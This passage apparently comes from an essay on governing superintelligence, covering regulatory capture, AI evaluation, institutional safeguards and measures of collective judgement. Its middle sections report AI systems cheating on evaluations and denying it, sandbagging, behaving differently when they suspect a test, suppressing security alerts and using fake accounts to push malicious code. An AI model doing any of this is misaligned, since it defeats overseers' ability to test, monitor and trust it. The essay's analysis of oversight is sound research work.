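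In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the sentencing program COMPAS if they received warnings about its limits. Nobody outside the company that made it could see how it worked, because the company claimed a trade secret. That obstacle was legal, and an engineer with the code could have explained the program. A superintelligence, by contrast, might reason in ways that nobody could follow even with complete access, in which case it could never give citizens reasons they could assess.

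The condition of non-domination comes from Pettit, the philosopher of group agency, who thinks people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The usual remedy is to reform the institution or replace its officials. Rost argues that this wouldn't help if the power came from the gap in ability, which would remain after any reform.

A superintelligence that did its job well would tend to acquire more jobs. Legislatures might hand over new areas one at a time, each by a proper vote. In a crisis, the superintelligence might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards because it had helped. Since policies affect each other, it could nearly always find a connection between its own area and the next. Courts that enforce clear limits might slow this expansion, and several AI systems that check each other might prevent a single failure from spreading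 everywhere.

A central bank may keep its reasoning private, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint someone else. These checks look independent because one can be weak without ruining the others. But people can't understand the reasons for a decision, evaluate its results or seriously challenge it unless they are able to judge the work. If a superintelligence were far beyond their ability to judge, they would lose all of these checks together.

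Rost's test could be criticised as rigged, because it takes conditions from democratic theory and applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost answers that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that they can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject the demand for understandable reasons. Rost considers this outcome-based argument the strongest case for rule by AI. Its weakness is that people would still need their own way to judge whether the outcomes were good, and the AI might understand that better than they did.

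### When people are in charge

People who oversee AI are in a better position than the people in Rost's example, because they hold the authority and the AI doesn't. They can also refuse what they don't understand. A town council can keep a chemical plant out without knowing any chemistry or proving that the plant is dangerous.

Approving something takes more knowledge. Suppose a council approves every model that its technical staff recommend, and the staff rely on a report that an AI system wrote. The council would keep its formal power, but the staff, or the AI, would really be making the decision. Rost thinks checks can fail together in this way wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system improve.

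Overseers who know little can safely keep a power to refuse, but they will struggle to decide what to approve. If they refused everything they couldn't check, the sick would wait indefinitely for cures that AI might find. The overseers would probably face strong pressure to approve, and they would have to rely on others for evidence.

### Money, jobs, access and AI

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this was the normal result, because a rule matters a lot to a few companies and only slightly to each member of the public. Companies may even want strict rules if these keep out competitors. For example, an expensive licence for frontier AI could benefit the three or four companies able to afford it.

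Companies that fund a regulator can influence it without buying any particular decision. Company fees provide nearly half of the FDA's budget. The fees for new drugs that Congress introduced in 1992 came with review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, though FDA staff disputed the data. Funding an AI regulator from general taxation would avoid this kind of influence, but legislators could then cut its budget when a company complained.

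Staff who move between regulators and industry can have divided loyalties. In 2008 a US offshore oil inspector carried out four inspections of one company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. But a regulator that hired nobody from AI companies would miss many of the people who understand frontier models. The prospect of a later job can also make officials stricter. A study of the SEC's lawyers found that those who later joined private firms had mostly pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show how good they were. A waiting period of a year or two would prevent the worst conflicts but deter some good candidates.

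Access is a more immediate problem for AI, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to avoid offending the company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, is a government body and doesn't depend on company fees. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. By November the two were working together again, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's tests in Anthropic's report on the next model.

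OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors reduce this danger but don't remove it. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which has a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will know that something is missing, though perhaps not how important it is.

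Overseers also use AI to assess AI, and the companies' own experience with this is not reassuring. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Oxford and the research group SaferAI. When an AI agent submits code for review, it includes its own explanation, which tends to shape what the reviewer sees. As agents write more of the code, documents and tests over time, any consistent blind spot can end up in the tests that should have caught it. People at Anthropic read only about thirty summaries a week of its internal coding agents' work.

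The agents can also interfere with their monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one OpenAI agent suppressed security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to them. A regulator could run its own monitor on its own computers, but it would still depend on a company it regulated if it bought the underlying model from that company.

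### Models that suspect a test

Even an overseer with full access may learn less from a test than it seems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, an overseer can learn little from the results about how it behaves at other times.

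Suppose an overseer runs 300 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If each test is independent, the highest rate p that fits this result at the usual 95% confidence level comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives about 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 12 were free of suspicion. Counting only those, the overseer could rule out nothing below about 22%.

That way of counting is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave the same way regardless. But in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that awareness of testing had shaped a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

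OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the test itself. To the researchers' surprise, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so an overseer could still use the tests to compare models, even if the rates they measured were wrong.

Tests of ability have similar problems. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns policymakers about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly so that it appears less dangerous. Models can also cheat, which makes them look more capable than they are. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated. When AISI asked the models about it, they admitted doing wrong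 less than half the time.

Good test results can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising tests, and either would produce the same good results.

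Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave unsound reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model claims to think nothing is real. This suggests that an overseer should give a failed test nearly full weight and a passed one much less.

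More realistic tests would help. In earlier work, AISI mostly removed the clues that models had been getting from the test environment, but the models could still recognise alignment tests from the tasks themselves. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. As Apollo Research (2026) points out, the EU asks companies in its code of practice for frontier models to leave a safety margin when they decide which risks to accept. A margin allows for uncertain evidence, but someone still has to decide how large it should be.

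### If the institution is the danger

An institution strong enough to stop dangerous AI could itself be dangerous. Suppose that after a serious incident a world council halts all frontier training, but exempts one government laboratory so that it can study the problem. A year later the laboratory has a much better model than anyone else, and the government that runs it does not want the halt to end. This could happen without anyone having planned it from the start. The council's inspectors would also know where every large data centre was and how its owners protected it, which would help anyone planning to seize them.

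Ancient Rome's constitution allowed a dictator to be given great power in an emergency for up to six months. He was supposed to preserve the existing order. In 458 BC, by tradition, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and resigned after about two weeks. Rost notes that such arrangements depend on outside pressure and believable consequences for anyone who stays on. By the first century BC, generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and although the six-month limit was still well known, nobody was strong enough to enforce it.

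Rotation is meant to replace members before they build up personal power. It also makes each member less worth bribing. But new members know less than the permanent staff. A 2002 survey of American state legislators found that term limits had increased the influence of governors and officials. On an AI council, frequent rotation might similarly increase the influence of the staff, the companies that brief new members, and whichever AI system prepares the papers.

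Splitting the mandate makes capture harder, because someone would have to win over several bodies. In the exempted laboratory's case, one body could order a halt and another could decide on exceptions. Törnberg recommends separating functions that need different standards of judgement and allowing independent appeals, but warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias. A split fails if one group appoints everybody. After Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it changed how the country chose constitutional judges and filled both the court and the media regulator with its own nominees. The bodies remained separate but had much less reason to disagree with the government.

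Published dissents let outsiders see that a decision was contested. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at its booster manufacturer argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the objection. A rule that dissents must reach the people who decide, and later the public, might have saved the crew. But decision-makers can still ignore a dissent. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had objected in public. And if all the members of an oversight body rely on the same misleading test, they may see no reason to dissent.

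When a power has an expiry date, somebody has to justify keeping it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put a time limit of about four years on some new surveillance powers, including the one that the NSA later used to collect records of Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed that power several times, and it lapsed only in 2020. For years most people didn't know about the phone records collection, so they couldn't object to it. Expiry works better if the public can see how officials have used a power and if renewal takes more than an ordinary majority. But companies can wait for a power to expire, and a halt on superintelligence could lapse because of a deadlock unrelated to AI.

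Courts can protect a company or a country from arbitrary treatment and order officials to obey the law. They are better at judging whether a council followed its own rules than whether its judgement of a model was right. Wisconsin's judges could restrict the use of COMPAS, but they never learned how it worked. A world council would be even harder to restrain if the strongest countries supported it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

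A simpler protection is to give the institution fewer powers and resources to abuse. If it could stop training runs but had no laboratory, no models of its own and no power to grant exemptions, whoever captured it could not use a halt to get ahead. The drawback is that scientists might need to train dangerous models to learn how to control them. A captured council could also do harm by stopping too much or by ignoring runs it should stop. But the world could recover from an unnecessary halt more easily than from one that left a single government with the only superintelligence.

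## Measuring a society's capacity to judge

A council that had started to judge badly could go on doing so for years if outsiders had no way to measure its judgement. The society it served could also get worse at judging without anyone noticing. A society's capacity to judge is how well it reaches accurate beliefs and well-reasoned decisions. To find out whether AI was improving it, researchers could measure several things:

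- accuracy on questions that have answers;
- the quality of people's reasoning where their values differ;
- how fast their judgements respond to new evidence;
- how much their judgements influence what happens.

Influence matters because a good judgement protects nobody if officials ignore it, though influence isn't strictly part of judging well. A small country might forecast AI incidents better than anyone else and still have no say over the companies that cause them.

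### Forecasts and the Brier score

Forecasts are a good test of accuracy because nobody knows the answers when people commit themselves, and everybody can check them later. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, averages the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

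Suppose a council gives an 80% chance to a serious AI incident this year, 30% to a new treaty and 60% to a pause by a leading developer. The incident happens, but the treaty and the pause don't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.16, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.25 the council would get by always saying 50%.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honesty. A member who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones.

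Researchers also have to decide what counts as a society's forecast. Suppose one person gives 90% to an event, another gives 30%, and it happens. Their individual scores average 0.25, but their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The average forecast never scores worse than the individuals do on average. A large gap would suggest that the society holds useful knowledge that most of its members lack.

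### How much of the gap help closes

To judge whether AI assistance is worth having, it helps to compare the improvement with how much improvement was possible:

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (best achievable − unaided)

If people answer 60% of questions correctly on their own and 75% with help, and the best achievable score is 90%, the help has closed half of the gap, since (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 1/2. The result is negative if people score lower with help.

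When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, such as a claim for an unpaid debt, the court may rule for the other side by default, and someone has to check that the paperwork justifies it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant made reviewers faster and raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6%, which implies a rise from about 88% to 94%. If perfect accuracy was possible, the assistant closed a little under half of the gap to it.

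The result depends on what counts as unaided. Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that extra help with judging an AI model's answers gave people no overall advantage over discussing the answers with the model. Measured from that baseline, the extra help closed roughly none of the gap. People with no access to the model might have been much easier to outperform.

The best achievable score is hard to find when no human can check the answers. Researchers can instead test people on questions that are too hard for them but not for everyone. For example, they might give non-experts medical questions and use doctors' scores as the ceiling. If AI help brings the non-experts close to that ceiling, similar help might work for doctors facing questions beyond their ability. Researchers can also plant faults in a program, or use mathematical claims that a proof checker has settled. They then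 know every answer and can set the ceiling at 100%. A 100% ceiling would reduce the share closed in the first example from one half to 15/40, or 37.5%.

All these substitutes are limited to things somebody could check. Engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they think of, and an AI system's own faults may be of other kinds.

If nobody knows any of the correct answers, researchers can't measure the assisted score either, but disagreement between panels still sets an upper limit on it. Suppose two panels answer the same yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20% of them. Each time they disagree, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. Agreement proves much less, because both panels may have asked the same AI and repeated its mistakes.

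### How fast judgements respond to evidence

The time between new evidence and a change of judgement is fairly easy to measure, and dividing it into stages can show where the delay occurred. Emissions of CFC-11, for example, began to rise around 2013, scientists reported the rise five years later, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Most of the delay was therefore in noticing the problem, so better monitoring would have helped more than faster diplomacy.

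Researchers need to measure whether people change their minds by the right amount, because a public that changed its mind with every headline would also look fast. They can do this in an experiment by choosing evidence whose strength they know. Suppose a group thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, then sees a test result that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds of danger should double from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of about 33%. A group that moved to 80% would have overreacted, and one that stayed at 20% would have ignored the result.

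### Whether groups have a general intelligence

A simpler approach would be to give a group something like an IQ test. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' performance, about as much as general intelligence usually does for individuals.

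This collective intelligence factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when a few people didn't do most of the talking. If the finding is right, an organisation could make better decisions by changing how its members work together, without recruiting cleverer people.

Other researchers had trouble confirming the general factor. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined six samples and concluded that the data did not support one. By late 2019 every replication attempt involving Woolley or her collaborators had succeeded, while every other attempt had failed at least partly. Most of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

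The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), is more favourable. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. How well a group collaborated predicted the factor better than its members' individual skill did. But Woolley was one of the researchers, so this wasn't the independent confirmation critics wanted. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed the same number of studies and groups and divided the factor into memory, attention and reasoning.

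*High-performing teams* describes a review that found a single factor fit groups' results only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and not on tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting motives. The paper also cites a moderate correlation of 0.26 between this factor and how groups did on other tasks. The correlation for members' average IQ was 0.06, but that figure came from only five samples.

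Even if the factor is real, it probably doesn't extend to societies. The groups in these studies had a handful of members who worked together for an hour or two and wanted the same result. Most members of a society never meet, so whether they take turns to speak means little. They also divide the work between them and often want different things.

The factor would also be hard to measure for humanity as a whole, because researchers find it by comparing many groups and there is only one humanity. They could compare countries, but there are fewer than 200, and they are not independent samples because they share news, scientists and, increasingly, AI models.

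### Reasoning where values differ

A Brier score can't show whether a society should accept a small risk of catastrophe in return for a cure. Researchers who study deliberation have tried to measure the quality of such judgements without deciding which answer is right. The Discourse Quality Index, for example, scores whether speakers justify their views and treat each other with respect. It is useful for comparing debates, but *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* notes that research has not established a threshold for good or bad deliberation.

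Polite, well-justified speech may also involve little reasoning. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reports on 1,980 runs in which five AI agents answered surveys on subjects from real citizens' assemblies. In most runs, the agents answered both before and after discussing the subject. On an automated version of the discourse index, which runs from 0 to 4, the AI discussions averaged 2.94 and a human deliberation scored 2.98. But the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated on views they already shared.

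The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures something closer to reasoning, namely whether a group's preferences fit its reasons. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, explain how it works. Each member rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, then ranks a short list of policies, usually fewer than ten. Researchers take every possible pair of members and calculate two correlations, each between −1 and 1. One, r, shows how similarly the two people rated the statements, and the other, q, how similarly they ranked the policies. If two people share most of their reasons, they should want similar policies. If they disagree about the reasons, they should disagree to about the same extent about what to do. In the form that Flechtner gives,

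DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r − q| over all pairs).

With invented figures for the three panel members Amir, Beth and Carlos, the calculation might look like this:

| Pair | Similarity of reasons (r) | Similarity of policies (q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Beth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Amir and Carlos | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Beth and Carlos | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The average difference is 0.2, so the panel scores 0.6. Beth and Carlos disagree about almost everything, but they raise the score because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about reasons. The index therefore doesn't simply reward consensus.

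Niemeyer and colleagues applied the DRI to an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors rated statements such as "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism", then ranked five options, from surfacing the road to closing it. At first they agreed on many of the statements but disagreed about the road, apparently because misleading campaigns on both sides had distorted the debate. Their DRI score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 as they deliberated. Scores also rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied, by about 0.11 on average. All the forums were in Western countries.

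The forums that improved most had spent time at the start building trust and agreeing on how to talk to each other. When the subject was complex and a group had not prepared in this way, expecting to influence policy may have made its reasoning worse. This is a problem for proposals to give an assembly real power over AI, though 19 forums are too few to settle the question.

The DRI can score random answers as if they reflected reasoning. If two people answer at random, both of their correlations tend to be close to zero. With r at 0.1 and q at −0.1, the difference is only 0.2, and the pair gets a fairly high score of 0.6. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) simulated random answers and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. Niemeyer and colleagues, who include Veri, had reported that random patterns score near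 zero. The simulations calculated the correlations differently, which may explain the conflict. Veri proposes lowering the score when both correlations are weak, which brings random groups close to zero and barely changes the results for most of the real forums.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample, bring some of its members together to deliberate much as a citizens' assembly does, and then ask the same questions again. People who stay at home answer both surveys as a control group. In 2019, more than 500 American voters took part in one such poll, and over 800 others formed the control group.

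These surveys can show that deliberation changed people's opinions and that they learned some facts, but not that their new opinions are better. Slanted briefing material could also produce a large change in opinion and high scores on a quiz based on that material.

### Influence over what happens

The simplest measure of influence, the number of a group's recommendations that a government adopts, gives the group credit for things the government already planned to do. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts 14. If the government had already planned 12 of those 14, the assembly changed the outcome on only two of the other eight recommendations, so its influence was closer to 25% than to 70%. Officials could make this measurable by sealing a written record of their plans before the assembly reports.

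Research on human agency has concentrated on individuals. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI can leave people with less control even when it does what they intend, because it can also change what they intend. The paper defines a person's agency as the total value of the worthwhile goals still open to that person, with each goal valued by how good and how achievable it is. It proposes that an AI system choose actions based on their usefulness plus their effect on everyone's agency, with a penalty for any goal that becomes less achievable.

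For example, a student might have three possible careers, worth 5, 4 and 3 to her, or 12 in total. An AI tutor pushes her so hard towards the first that it becomes worth 11, while the others fall to 1 each. The simple total rises to 13. If goals that have lost value count at only a quarter of their remaining value, the total falls to 11.5, so the tutor has reduced her agency.

This states the problem clearly, but nobody knows how to put such numbers on a real person's future. Mitelut and colleagues accept that working out the effects on everyone would take an impossible amount of computation. Perhaps their most useful point for measurement is that people can feel in control without being in control, so asking them how they feel isn't enough.

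Helping one person can also reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one person in a simple grid world shared with a bystander. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost agency in 27% to 96% of the simulated worlds. A society could have millions of satisfied users, each with an assistant that serves them, and still leave many people with less control.

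Other researchers test how AI models treat users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, gave 25 models 3,000 simulated requests covering six behaviours, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Average scores for each behaviour ranged from 24% to 42%. Newer models may do better, but a more basic difficulty is that the 468 people who rated some of the answers often disagreed about which ones supported the user's agency.

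The best evidence from real use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. It mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

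Among conversations that users rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got more approval than usual. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether AI helps people judge for themselves.

### Two hard cases

Two imaginary countries show what each of these measures could miss. In one, nearly everyone consults the same AI, which gradually persuades them all of the same opinions and makes them more confident. In the other, people study the evidence and reach a sensible conclusion, and their government ignores it.

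| Measure | One AI persuades everyone | A sound judgement is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Good while the AI is right, terrible when it is wrong | Good |
| Share of gap closed | High if the AI does well on the test questions | High if people had help |
| Collective intelligence tests | High if groups may use the AI | Possibly high |
| Deliberative Reason Index | Close to 1 | High |
| Before-and-after surveys | A large change of opinion | A well-informed change of opinion |
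| Speed of response | Fast, if the AI passes on the news | Fast for opinion, slow for policy |
| Tests of personal agency | Might show a problem | No problem, as individuals still think for themselves |
| Contested decisions that change | Possibly many | Almost none |

The persuaded country scores alarmingly well. Suppose its people used to give 60% to whichever answer was more likely, and now give 95% to whatever the AI favours. When the AI is right, their Brier score on a question improves from 0.16 to almost zero. When it is wrong, they score 0.90. If the AI is right nine times in ten, their average is still an excellent 0.09. But the average doesn't show that everyone will be wrong together on the tenth question, and their earlier successes won't help if that question is whether superintelligence is safe.

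The DRI doesn't expose the problem any better. If everyone adopts the same reasons and policies, both correlations are 1 for every pair and the country gets a perfect score. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that conformity on both reasons and preferences would raise the score. They reply that participants answer the surveys in private, where they gain nothing by conforming, and that scores also improved among people who continued to disagree. This is a good answer for a citizens' jury, but it is much weaker when an AI talks to people privately and actually changes their minds.

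Measuring how far apart people's answers are would help. In the human assemblies that Flechtner examined, the average distance between members' survey answers fell slightly during deliberation, from 18.8 to 17.6. The groups of AI agents started at about 6.5. If the distance between the public's answers fell from the human figure towards the AI one, that would be worth investigating. But people's answers also become more alike when they all learn something true, so researchers would need to find out whether the AI or the evidence had persuaded them. They could give some participants the same evidence with a different AI and see whether those participants reached the same conclusion.

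Researchers could also test people without the AI. A talk by a researcher at Anthropic, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, suggests measuring how much people's skills decay when they rely on AI, and how easily they can take back control. If people in the persuaded country could no longer explain or defend their opinions without help, their good scores would reflect the AI's ability rather than their own.

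In the country with the unresponsive government, only the measure of effect on decisions reveals the problem. But a low figure could also mean that officials had good reasons to refuse, so they should have to publish their reasons.

### A trial and how it could fail

Researchers could combine these measures in one trial. They might choose 1,200 people by lot and divide them at random into 120 groups of ten. Forty groups would work without AI. Another 40 would have an AI adviser that gives its opinion, with 20 groups using one company's model and 20 using another's. The last 40 would have an AI tool that finds and quotes evidence but gives no opinion.

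Every group would answer the same 100 factual questions, including 20 that the advisers are known to get wrong. The groups would also forecast events over the coming year and consider one question about values, such as how much risk to accept from a medical AI system. The researchers would survey members' reasons and preferences before and after, and introduce a new piece of evidence halfway through. A month later, everyone would answer new questions without AI. A regulator with a real decision to make would seal its plans at the start and promise to reply publicly to the groups' conclusions.

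The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as failure, or they could always find some number that had improved. Reasonable signs of failure would include:

- Groups with an adviser close less than a tenth of the gap on the factual questions.
- They do much worse than unaided groups on the 20 questions that the advisers get wrong, even if their overall score is higher.
- Members who had AI help do worse without it a month later than people who never had it.
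- Groups reach different conclusions about acceptable risk depending on which company's model advised them.
- Members' answers become far more alike than those of the unaided groups, and they can't give the evidence that changed their minds.
- Groups move as much in response to weak evidence as to strong evidence.
- The regulator changes none of its sealed plans where the groups disagreed with them, and gives no convincing reasons.

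The exact thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary. A single decision by one regulator would also be weak evidence about influence in general, so the trial would need to be repeated with other decisions and in other countries.

Averaging the results into one score would be a mistake. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of separate capacities, including learning, planning and acting without outside control, and a society's capacity to judge seems to need the same treatment. A trial that scored 90% each for accuracy, reasoning and speed but zero for influence would average 67.5%, which looks decent even though the public had changed nothing.
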